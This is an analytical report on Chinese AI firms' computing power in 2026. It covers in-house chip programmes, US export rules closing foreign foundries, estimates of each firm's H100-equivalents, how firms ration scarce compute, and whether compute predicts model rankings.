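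Baidu is Kunlunxin's largest customer, according to trend.at's *Baidus KI-Sparte plant Börsengang mit 50 Mrd. Dollar* (2026), and could use many more chips. Its revenue from renting out GPUs (graphics processors, such as Nvidia's) rose 191 percent in the third quarter, Eastmoney's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026) reports. Baidu also expects Kunlunxin's sales to other customers to grow because Chinese buyers will have no alternative to domestic chips, according to ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026).

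Kunlunxin has reportedly used its planned share sale to find chip buyers. It applied in January for a Hong Kong listing and hopes for a valuation of $50 billion. The Information reported that investors had to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

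Such a condition would normally suggest that the chips were hard to sell, but during a shortage a cloud company might welcome the chance to reserve some. Either way, orders that come with shares are weak evidence that customers prefer Kunlun to other chips.

### ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, eWeek reported that the company was developing custom inference chips, but it has not announced a product or a production volume. The same month, *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance was working with the American chip company Qualcomm on a processor due in early 2027. Qualcomm was to speed up the design and help secure factory capacity.

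A CPU runs a server and feeds data to its accelerators, so this one would not replace an Nvidia or Huawei accelerator. A week later, *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the work with Qualcomm as an AI accelerator. ByteDance may have both projects, but there is little evidence that its own accelerator is close to production.

According to Yicai, ByteDance disclosed in December that it had pretrained its Seed-OSS models entirely on Chinese chips, and said the experience would help with larger training runs on the next generation. It should also help ByteDance's chip designers decide what a training accelerator needs.

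Tencent has invested in Enflame, a Shanghai chip designer, and buys its accelerators. It also buys from Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, according to a source of The Information cited by 杨 (2026) in *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO*. Working through partners spares Tencent most of the design cost and lets it switch if one chip disappoints. But when supplies run short, Baidu could put its own needs ahead of Tencent's, as Tencent put its own ahead of its cloud customers' in 2025.

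### Why foreign factories are closed to them

Chinese designers used to rely on TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, which own the most advanced contract chip factories. Samsung, for instance, made Baidu's first Kunlun chip.

Having their own chips made abroad became much harder for Chinese AI firms after Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Huawei used a front company called Sophgo, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which covers processors made with 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced technology. A factory must presume that such a chip is a controlled data center accelerator, and so needs a license to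 export it, unless it can show otherwise.

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* sets out the three original ways to do that. The November 2026 rule closed two of them to Chinese designers.

| Way to overcome the presumption | Chinese designers before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A designer that BIS has approved or authorized attests that the chip's performance is below the limits | Open only with that status | Unchanged |
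| The factory packages the chip outside China and verifies its transistor count | Open | Closed |
| A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies the count | Open | Closed |

The usual limit is 30 billion transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. A factory can estimate the count from the die size and the manufacturing process, so it doesn't have to rely on the designer's account of the chip's speed.

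A designer could get around the rule by dividing a powerful chip into parts. Three dies with 27 billion transistors each would pass separately but together match an H100. ETNews' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, explains that BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from doing this through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The two closures therefore also apply to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

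The remaining route, becoming an authorized designer, offers Chinese AI firms little. An applicant must give the factory information about its end users, which the factory passes to BIS, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. BIS put an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List in November, so it is unlikely to trust T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit. Even an authorized designer could not use this route for a powerful accelerator, because it must still attest that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the control limits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

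Thus, even before November, no foreign manufacturer could lawfully make a chip like the V900 without a license from BIS. The new restrictions matter more for smaller processors, including ByteDance's CPU. If BIS considers ByteDance the designer, TSMC or Samsung would probably need a license to make the CPU. If BIS considers Qualcomm the designer, Qualcomm itself might be able to vouch for the chip.

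Garcia Herrero expects the change to make AI firms compete with makers of phone and car chips for SMIC's limited capacity. Some of those makers can no longer use foreign factories as easily. Huawei reportedly has priority over all these companies.

### Whether these chips add to China's supply

T-Head and Kunlunxin together shipped about 220,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, a sixth of the total from suppliers other than Nvidia. Most of those chips added nothing to the total supply if Huawei and Cambricon could have used the same factory time and memory to make their own.

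Competition for substrates and the government's role in dividing up SMIC's output both support that view. Beijing would not need to ration capacity if there were enough for every designer.

HBM is probably the tightest limit. A V900 has 1.5 times as much memory as an Ascend 950DT, so if both use HBM from the same Chinese suppliers, 100,000 V900s would use the memory needed for 150,000 Ascend 950DTs. The V900 would then add to China's computing power only if it did more than 1.5 times as much work as a 950DT, which nobody outside T-Head can yet check.

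In-house chips can add to supply when they use parts that Huawei would have left idle. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have spare capacity because Huawei lacks HBM. If so, Baidu could have SMIC make an inference chip with slower, more plentiful memory without reducing the output of Huawei's HBM-based chips. But Huawei also uses such memory in its 950PR, and the new demand from phone and car companies will use up some of the spare capacity.

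A chip tailored to its workload can also serve more users with the same amount of silicon and memory. Alibaba and Baidu are well placed to tailor their chips because they also design the models that run on them, but neither has published measurements of the gain.

Through 2026, in-house design has probably redistributed more computing power than it has added. Alibaba has gained the most, with about a quarter as many accelerators as Huawei shipped in the first half of the year. Developers without a chip program have to rent or buy what the larger firms are willing to supply.

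## Which firms have the most compute

ByteDance almost certainly has more compute than any other Chinese AI firm. Alibaba and Tencent come next, and the specialist model developers have far less. Precise figures are hard to get because almost no Chinese firm says how many chips it uses. ByteDance is especially hard to assess because it is private and, unlike Alibaba and Tencent, does not publish quarterly results.

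### Adding up a firm's chips

If one knows which chips a firm can use, one can convert them to H100-equivalents and add them up:

H100-equivalents = (N₁ × TPP₁ + N₂ × TPP₂ + …) ÷ 15,832

Each N is the number of chips of one type, and 15,832 is the TPP of an H100. The table applies the formula to the ByteDance deals with published chip counts.

| ByteDance's chips | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
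|---|---|---|---|
| B300-class chips rented from Oracle in Southeast Asia | 250,000 | 2.3 | 575,000 |
| B200s rented from Aolani in Malaysia | 36,000 | 2.3 | 83,000 |
| B200s rented from Nscale in Norway | 2,304 | 2.3 | 5,000 |
| H200s received by August 2026 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX chips due in 2026 | 100,000 | 0.18 | 18,000 |
| Total | | | About 690,000 |

The Iluvatar order is the second-largest by number of chips, but it adds little computing power because each chip has less than a fifth of an H100's TPP, according to ChinaTalk's figures.

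The total could be too low because it leaves out ByteDance's H20s and all the chips the company bought from Huawei and Cambricon, its two largest Chinese suppliers. It could also be too high because five-sixths of it comes from the Oracle cluster, and the figure of 250,000 chips there is SemiAnalysis's forecast for the summer of 2026.

### Where the numbers come from

Lease contracts are the best evidence of how much compute ByteDance has because they often specify the number and type of chips. But journalists find only some of them, and a lease can fall through, as Tencent's lease with Oracle did.

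License records show the buyer and the exact number of chips it may buy, but not how many it has received. BIS approved 150,000 chips for ByteDance, which had received about 10,000 by August.

Chip makers' sales are a better guide to a country's compute than to a firm's. Analysts estimate how many units of a chip Nvidia sold by dividing its revenue from that chip by the chip's price. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers have officially bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia since 2022, but it does not break that total down by firm.

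ByteDance spent about 85 billion yuan ($12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized by Interactive Brokers. Nvidia sold only about $5 billion of H20s to all its customers that year, so unless the report is wrong, most of ByteDance's money must have gone to other Nvidia products or to chips in data centers abroad.

Analysts can often estimate an American firm's compute from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers, and converts the power into 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, it divides OpenAI's cloud spending by the rental price of an H100, which gives 1.64 million.

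ByteDance's AI compute cannot be estimated from its data center capacity alone. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centers at more than 24 gigawatts and says the largest internet company leases a fifth of it. ServerNews identifies that company as ByteDance (*ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР*, 2026). A fifth would be about 4.8 gigawatts, two and a half times OpenAI's capacity and enough to power 3.2 million H100s. But ByteDance also needs ordinary servers to store and deliver Douyin's videos, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the power goes to AI.

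### Errors in the total

A chip that one firm owns and another rents can appear in both firms' totals. If Moonshot rented 1,000 chips from Alibaba's cloud, for example, adding up the two firms' compute would count those chips twice. Epoch AI avoids this by publishing separate estimates for the owners and the users of chips. A comparison of AI developers would ideally exclude the chips that Alibaba and Tencent rent to other firms, but neither company discloses that number.

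The formula also counts idle chips as if they were working. ChinaTalk ran into this problem when it estimated China's total compute from the work Chinese firms do. It calculated that serving users keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running at all times. It then made three adjustments:

1. Chips in service are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference.
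2. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
3. Only about 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk had separately counted chips by source and also arrived at 2.8 million, which it took as a sign that both estimates were roughly right. But the last step seems to adjust for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes them. Under ChinaTalk's assumptions, an average of about 270,000 H100-equivalents are in use at any moment. Dividing that by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

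The formula also leaves out how well the chips are connected. It gives the same total for 10,000 H100s in one building and for ten separate groups of 1,000, although only the first could train a large model quickly. Connections matter less for inference. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one B300 does the inference work of three to five Ascend chips. A B300's TPP is at least 3 times that of an Ascend 910C or 4.5 times that of an Ascend 950, so H100-equivalents seem to be a fair guide to inference on these chips.

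### The ranking

| Group | Firm | Best available figure, in H100-equivalents | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ByteDance | About 690,000 in known deals | 2026 | High that it ranks first, low for the number |
| 1 | Alibaba | No total. Its own chip unit had sold about 70,000 | Early 2026 | Low |
| 1 | Tencent | No total. About 24,000 in known deals | 2026 | Low |
| 2 | Huawei | 81,000 at its Horinger site | November 2026 | Medium for the site, low for the firm |
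| 2 | Baidu | No total. Its own chip unit had sold about 26,000 | Early 2026 | Low |
| 3 | DeepSeek | At least 13,000 | 2023 | Medium, as a minimum |
| 3 | Zhipu and MiniMax | Less than 39,000 together | 2025 | Medium |
| 3 | Moonshot | No total. About 5,000 in a planned cluster | Due in 2027 | Low |
| 3 | StepFun, a Shanghai start-up | No reliable figure | | |

ByteDance's lead depends heavily on foreign data centers. About 96 percent of the 690,000 H100-equivalents are outside China, and the companies renting them to ByteDance need US licenses to continue after February 17, 2027. Without those licenses, Alibaba or Tencent might overtake ByteDance, depending on how many H20s and Chinese chips each firm has in China.

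Alibaba and Tencent rank above Huawei and Baidu mainly on the basis of their spending, because few of their chip deals are public. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, according to the Bank of Finland's BOFIT *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026). In the June quarter that followed, Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan and Tencent spent 52.8 billion, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026).

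Alibaba is probably second. It has its own chip unit, T-Head, which ChinaTalk estimates had sold 470,000 accelerators by early 2026. Most were weak, averaging 0.15 H100-equivalents each, and some went to other companies. But Tencent spent more in the September quarter than Alibaba had in the June quarter, so Tencent could easily be ahead.

Huawei is difficult to rank because it sells most of the chips it makes. Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure covers one site, and Huawei rents some of its computing power to cloud customers.

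Estimates of Huawei's output also leave its position uncertain. The Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei's 2026 production will be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or roughly 140,000 to 370,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate is more than twice the top of that range. Huawei could rival Alibaba if it kept a large share of its output, but that would leave fewer chips for customers who are already waiting.

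By ChinaTalk's count, Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, had sold about 200,000 accelerators by early 2026. On average they were even weaker than T-Head's, so together they would equal only about 26,000 H100s.

The minimum estimate of DeepSeek's compute consists of its parent company's 10,000 A100s and the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek. The total would rise to about 94,000 H100-equivalents if DeepSeek received all 160,000 Ascend 950DTs planned for its data center in Inner Mongolia, which will probably not happen before 2027.

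### What Tencent's 81.4 billion yuan could buy

Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan (about $12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier. The table shows how many accelerators Tencent could have bought with the full amount. Analytics Insight's *ByteDance Plans $14 Billion NVIDIA H200 Chip Purchase to Expand AI Capacity* gives the first price, about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 module.

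| Purchase | Price per chip (yuan) | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s at Nvidia's price for China | 187,500 | 434,000 | 434,000 |
| H200s at the price a Chinese university paid in October | 437,350 | 186,000 | 186,000 |
| Ascend 910Cs at the September price | 110,000 | 740,000 | 560,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs at the September price | 250,000 | 326,000 | 165,000 |

The same amount of money could buy from 165,000 to 560,000 H100-equivalents. In practice, Tencent could not have bought any of these quantities. BIS had licensed only 75,000 Nvidia chips for the company by May, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs in all of 2026.

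Besides chips, Tencent's capital spending total includes data centers, land, office campuses and intellectual property, according to its results announcement. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia equipment made up about 30 percent of Microsoft's and Meta's capital spending in 2024. If Tencent spent the same share on accelerators, it would have spent 24 billion yuan on them, enough for 50,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the table. Tencent's share could well be higher, since it was expanding its AI infrastructure much faster in 2026 than those companies were in 2024.

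Equipment also does not start working in the quarter when a firm records the spending. Tencent had paid only 65.1 billion of the 81.4 billion yuan in cash, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

Depreciation, the gradual write-off of equipment, is a better guide to what is running because it starts when equipment is ready for use. Tencent's quarterly depreciation of buildings and equipment rose by 2.4 billion yuan between the second and third quarters. If Tencent writes off new servers over five years, the rise implies that about 49 billion yuan of equipment had entered service. The rest may have been waiting for installation, or it may have arrived too late in the quarter to add much to depreciation.

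Capital spending also leaves out most rented compute. Tencent records its prepayments for computing power under operating cash flow, as 卫夕指北 explains, so the 81.4 billion yuan does not include them. Tencent prepaid roughly 86 billion yuan in the quarter. If all of that went to rent, it would pay for about 630,000 H100s for one year, or 125,000 for five years, at $2.35 per chip-hour. But Tencent is leaving some of these contracts, so it will not get all the compute it paid for.

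Tencent went from net cash to net debt in six months because of its prepayments and capital spending. Its borrowings rose from 251 billion yuan at the start of the year to 380 billion at the end of September. Tencent is not in financial trouble, since its stakes in listed companies are worth more than 500 billion yuan. Its net debt indicates strong demand for compute but does not measure how much it obtained.

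Capital spending can be a misleading measure of how much compute a firm has. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent spent only 13 billion yuan because it could not get enough chips, although it had 102 billion yuan more cash than debt. A year later it was buying at inflated prices, so part of the increase in its spending reflects the shortage rather than additional compute. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, expects equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028.

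### What the younger firms spend

Unlike most Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed their spending on compute for research and development when they prepared to list their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models the two companies had released. At both companies, final training runs accounted for less than half of the spending. Most of the rest would have gone to experiments, failed runs and unreleased models.

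A firm therefore needs much more compute than the cost of its best-known model suggests. DeepSeek's published cost figure for V3, for instance, covers only the training of the released model.

Zhipu and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in a year as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025, so the two companies must have spent less than $680 million combined. At $2 per H100-hour, that would rent at most 39,000 H100s for the whole year. The true number is probably lower, because small customers usually pay more per hour. ByteDance's lease with Aolani alone would provide more than twice as much compute as 39,000 H100s.

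Estimating a company's chips from its spending is uncertain, even when the company rents nearly all its compute. Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI in 2025, yet an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data center capacity at about 75 percent of OpenAI's at year-end. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. The compute estimates for Zhipu and MiniMax could be off by a similar factor, but an error of that size would not move either company into the group above.

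### Why some firms have so much more

Cash is the most important difference between the firms. ByteDance made a profit of about $50 billion in 2025 and was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report retold by Aesop Academy (2026). In December 2025 it had planned to spend only 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion), according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. A ByteDance investor cited by EqualOcean said the company had more freedom than Alibaba and Tencent because it was not publicly listed.

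The $70 billion is best read as an upper limit. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) of AI capital spending for all of China in 2026. If ByteDance spent $70 billion in 2026, Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan every quarter, and Tencent added 81.4 billion yuan to the 166 billion it had spent by September, the three would spend about 985 billion yuan, more than the forecast for the whole country. Some of that would not be for AI, but the forecast also covers Baidu, Huawei and everyone else.

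Even the largest firms have begun to raise outside money. Alibaba's operations brought in 22.9 billion yuan in the June quarter, a third of its capital spending, and it later sold $10.2 billion of new shares. ByteDance signed a $29.6 billion loan agreement, InternetUA reports.

Smaller developers have much less to borrow against. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) reports an estimate that six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, have $11 billion in annual AI revenue, of which ByteDance has $4 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together have $105 billion. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". DeepSeek has been seeking at least $11.9 billion from investors, about twice what its 160,000 Ascend chips would cost at the September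 price.

Money has not always been enough to get computing power, as Tencent found in 2025. DeepSeek's early stockpile of chips helps explain how it kept up with much richer companies, though the stockpile was much less of an advantage by late 2026.

Foreign chips are more useful to a firm with a business abroad. ByteDance can switch its rented chips to serving TikTok's users between training runs, so it has less risk of paying for idle machines. But firms that rely on foreign chips have had the most to lose since the November 2026 rule.

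A firm's standing with the Chinese government affects which chips it can get. DeepSeek was among the firms that officials said could buy some H200s, despite being far smaller than Alibaba and ByteDance. Its work on Huawei's chips fits Beijing's aims, which may have helped. Zhipu's main handicap is its standing with the US government, which put it on the Entity List.

A large chip purchase is less risky for a firm with its own cloud business, because the firm can rent out chips it does not need and take them back when it does. Tencent's revenue from renting out graphics chips grew by more than 30 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, after efficiency gains freed some of its capacity. Moonshot and other developers without a cloud business rent chips that the owner can later take back.

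### Compared with OpenAI

OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. ByteDance's known deals in 2026 come to about 40 percent of that, even with an extra year to add chips. To match OpenAI's 2025 level, ByteDance would need over a million additional H100-equivalents in H20s and Chinese chips, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

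The comparison probably overstates ByteDance's position relative to OpenAI's, because OpenAI uses its chips to develop and run AI models, while ByteDance may use some of its chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements.

The gap is much wider for the younger firms. DeepSeek's known Nvidia chips equal less than 1 percent of OpenAI's compute. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times. That estimate is roughly right for the start-ups but too high for ByteDance.

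In May 2026, Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cited an estimate that OpenAI had about as much compute as China's entire AI industry. ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China, including rented chips, suggests that OpenAI still had less at the end of 2025. But according to Epoch AI (2026), OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If its compute grew in proportion, it would end 2026 with about 5 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 4.6 million that IFP forecast for all of China.

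## What scarcity changes, and whether compute decides whose models lead

Even ByteDance and Tencent cannot get as many chips as they want, so every Chinese AI firm has to divide its chips among training, experiments and paying users. Users have taken a growing share. China's daily token use rose from about 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to about 500 trillion in June 2026, according to official and industry figures in the 21st Century Business Herald's *国产算力 涉过那条河* (2026). The two figures may not count tokens in the same way.

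### How firms divide their chips

In the first half of 2026, Moonshot used about three times as much compute for inference as for training, an industry expert told investors, according to the 21st Century Business Herald. At that ratio, even a small rise in use can take a lot of compute away from training:

Cut in training compute = growth in inference × (inference compute ÷ training compute)

A firm with 20,000 chips might use 15,000 to serve users and 5,000 for training. If use grows by 10 percent and the firm cannot get more chips, it would have to move 1,500 chips from training to serving users, a 30 percent cut to training. It can avoid this by making inference more efficient, raising prices or turning users away.

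Researchers then compete for the chips set aside for development. For *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量*, 李 (2026) interviewed several researchers, who remained anonymous. One at a large company could use more than 1,000 chips at peak times, and another had several hundred on an ordinary day. A researcher at an independent developer sometimes spent half a day securing one or two servers for an experiment. He thought his company could pool all its chips to train a new model, but it could hardly run a second attempt at the same time, so a failure would delay the whole schedule.

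Firms also match chips to tasks. One researcher ran some checks on H20s because the work would have kept one of Nvidia's newer chips only about 40 percent busy.

Scarcity also affects how firms train agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, and a single attempt at a long task can take five to ten hours. A data supplier told 李 that developers short of chips mostly skip reinforcement learning for long tasks and fine-tune the model on finished examples instead.

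大G看科技 argues that firms short of compute cut small experiments before they cut the size of their models. If so, the damage would appear in model rankings only about six months later, when the missing experiments would have led to a better model.

### Turning users away

Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on July 19, 2026, three days after it released Kimi K3. In a notice reproduced in full in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026), the company said that requests over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached the limit of its clusters. Moonshot promised to devote its existing compute to current subscribers and reopen gradually as it added more. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) connects the pause to China's wider chip shortage. *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that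 demand was growing both in China and abroad.

The company also planned to sell its coding tool separately from its main service so it could match compute to users more precisely. An agent can use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task, compared with a few thousand for a simpler request, so a few heavy users can occupy much of a cluster.

Moonshot had another way to serve customers. Because it publishes its models' weights, foreign cloud companies can run K3 on their own chips, and Moonshot was negotiating with several American ones for a share of the revenue, Huxiu reports. Such deals would bring in money without using Moonshot's chips, but would not help it train its next model.

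DeepSeek limited its free service instead. From November 15, its app told users that because of a lack of compute, it no longer supported long chats left inactive for 72 hours and could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. Caixin's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that many users complained and some offered to pay for a subscription.

The limit on old chats probably saves more compute than it seems. Without its stored work on the earlier tokens, DeepSeek would process roughly 35 times as many tokens for the average request in its published figures.

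### Raising prices

Companies that sell models through an API, which lets other firms' software use them, can also ration compute by raising prices. *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (张, 2026) attributes DeepSeek's price increase for V4-Pro to its dependence on scarce high-end chips. Huxiu reports that ByteDance also raised API prices as serving Doubao's users took compute away from training and the company released its best models more slowly.

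A popular free product like Doubao is expensive to run when chips are scarce. *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* (高 and 陈, 2026) reports that Doubao had more than 200 million daily users by mid-2026 but earned less than 1 million yuan a day. It estimates from API prices and users' habits that the app cost tens of millions of yuan a day to run.

ByteDance has since moved AI resources from consumer products toward services for businesses. Its video generator, Seedance, earns $2 billion a year at current rates, mostly from businesses. That roughly covers Doubao's computing costs. Doubao said in October that training and running video models took only about 10 percent of ByteDance's compute, according to 华龙网's *豆包回应“国内超一半算力在造爽剧”* (2026). ByteDance therefore seems to earn far more per chip from video than from Doubao.

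Scarcity has not made every model more expensive. 卫夕指北 reports that Tencent's Hy4 Flash costs 95 percent less than Hy4. Zhipu cut its inference cost per token by about 80 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 大G看科技, but its gross margin still fell from 50 to 26.4 percent.

### Renting from a rival

Many smaller developers rent chips from the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all of which also develop competing models. Some of these cloud providers also own shares in smaller developers. Alibaba disclosed in its 2024 annual report that it had bought about 36 percent of Moonshot for around $800 million, and Tencent has invested in Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.

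Zhipu became especially dependent on Chinese clouds after BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. It stopped buying AI chips, and computing services made up 71.8 percent of its research and development spending in the first half of that year, according to 大G看科技.

When chips are scarce, their owner gains the most. It can serve its own products first, as Tencent did in 2025, or raise the rent. 大G看科技 cites an index of monthly H100 rents in China that rose 9.36 percent in one week in early November 2026. The owner can also see roughly how much compute a rival that rents from it uses and when, though this does not reveal the rival's data or methods. If the owner holds shares in the tenant, it benefits from the tenant's success as well as from the rent.

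Start-ups cannot simply move to China's idle data centers. The 21st Century Business Herald reports that some new centers use less than 30 percent of their capacity, but that local ones often have chips too weak to pretrain a large model and lack the engineers to tune the software. Competition for better chips may get worse. An investor told 李 that large firms shut out of foreign data centers would buy every suitable chip they could find in China.

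Tencent changed its policy on selling compute during 2026. In the second quarter, its managers said the company could make a profit of more than 30 percent by reselling compute it had paid for in advance, but would not do so. In the third quarter, Tencent put more of its compute into renting out graphics chips and selling access to models. Revenue from model access more than tripled from the previous quarter, and Tencent's results announcement reports that cloud revenue grew 35 percent from a year earlier. 卫夕指北 attributes the policy change to more efficient inference and to investors' worries about returns on AI.

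Cloud companies also depend to some extent on the start-ups that rent computing power from them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company's office agent, WorkBuddy, had become the largest customer of nearly all of China's open-weight models. Tencent therefore needs good models from the start-ups as well as their rent. A developer with a popular model can also offer its products on several clouds, but this gives it little leverage if none of them has chips to spare.

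### Compute rank and model rank

If compute alone decided whose models led, ByteDance would have the best Chinese language models, and the specialist developers would trail Alibaba and Tencent. The table lists the compute groups from the previous section alongside evidence about their firms' models.

| Firm | Compute group | Evidence about its models |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 1 (most compute) | Seed 2.0 received a muted response in February 2026. Its video model was among the world's best |
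| Tencent | 1 | Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena on November 6, 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025 |
| Zhipu | 3 | Many saw GLM-5, released in February 2026, as the first Chinese rival to Anthropic's Opus models |
| Moonshot | 3 | Several outside evaluations in July 2026 put K3 close to the best closed foreign models |

Tencent's position fits the claim, but ByteDance's does not. *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026) reports that GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were clearly ahead of ByteDance's language model in coding. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told its model team in July that he could accept being behind the industry for a time.

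The only independent ranking in the table from autumn 2026 is Agent Arena's, which compares models on measures such as task success and user satisfaction. Its result dates from two days after Hy4's release, and Tencent chose to publicize it, so it is weak evidence of a lasting lead.

Moonshot looks strong in market data from the same season. Chinese models received 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models, and Kimi alone accounted for 61 percent, according to a November report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Huxiu. But buyers also care about price and ease of use, and these figures exclude closed models.

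A fair comparison would use the compute each firm had while it was training its model, not when it released the model. Tencent spent heavily in the third quarter of 2026, but some of the equipment it bought was probably not running in time to help train Hy4. Nobody has published figures for the compute these firms had during training.

### Why some firms outperform their compute

Some of the mismatches may come from undercounting compute. An industry source told the 21st Century Business Herald that DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on rented H200s, which would not appear in estimates based on the chips it bought. Moonshot's total compute is unknown, but the delay it expects if it loses foreign compute suggests it rented a lot.

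Zhipu may also have more compute than its old spending figures imply. 张 reports that the company runs inference on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips. These could equal anywhere from 18,000 H100s, if they resemble Iluvatar's chips, to 76,000, if they are Ascend 910Cs. Having more compute than estimated could explain why the start-ups did so well, but not why ByteDance, with hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, fell behind.

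Focus explains ByteDance's lag in coding better than a shortage of chips does. The compute in its known deals could in theory repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about four hours, so it had enough chips for a model of that size. 陈 and 高 report that China's large technology firms realized too late how important coding had become. ByteDance also had to serve Doubao's very large audience, while Moonshot and Zhipu could concentrate on language models. By August, ByteDance was trying to catch up in coding and had postponed Doubao 2.2, according to 钛媒体's *独家｜字节豆包2.2推迟发布，Coding疯狂补课*.

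Efficiency helps the smaller firms too. The American AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Huxiu, noted that Moonshot had built K3 with limited access to graphics chips. But Moonshot and DeepSeek publish many of their methods, which richer firms can copy and apply to more chips. An efficiency lead should therefore shrink unless the smaller firm keeps finding improvements.

The effect of talent is harder to separate from that of compute, because firms often invest in both at once. Tencent rebuilt its model team from scratch and, by Lau's account, reached China's top tier in less than a year. Its computing budget also grew enormously over that period. Some evidence suggests that firms value experience above chips alone. Meituan, a delivery company, spent three years learning to train on Chinese chips before using 50,000 of them for LongCat-2.0, released in June 2026. A researcher told 李 that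 competitors then tried to hire Meituan's engineers.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, saves a firm the compute and expert labor needed to produce good training data. The White House accused Moonshot of distillation but has not shown how much K3 gained from it. ByteDance decided against distillation. According to Yicai, Zhu Wenjia, a manager of ByteDance's model team, argued that distillation can hide whether a firm's own training methods work, because the borrowed data improves the results anyway.

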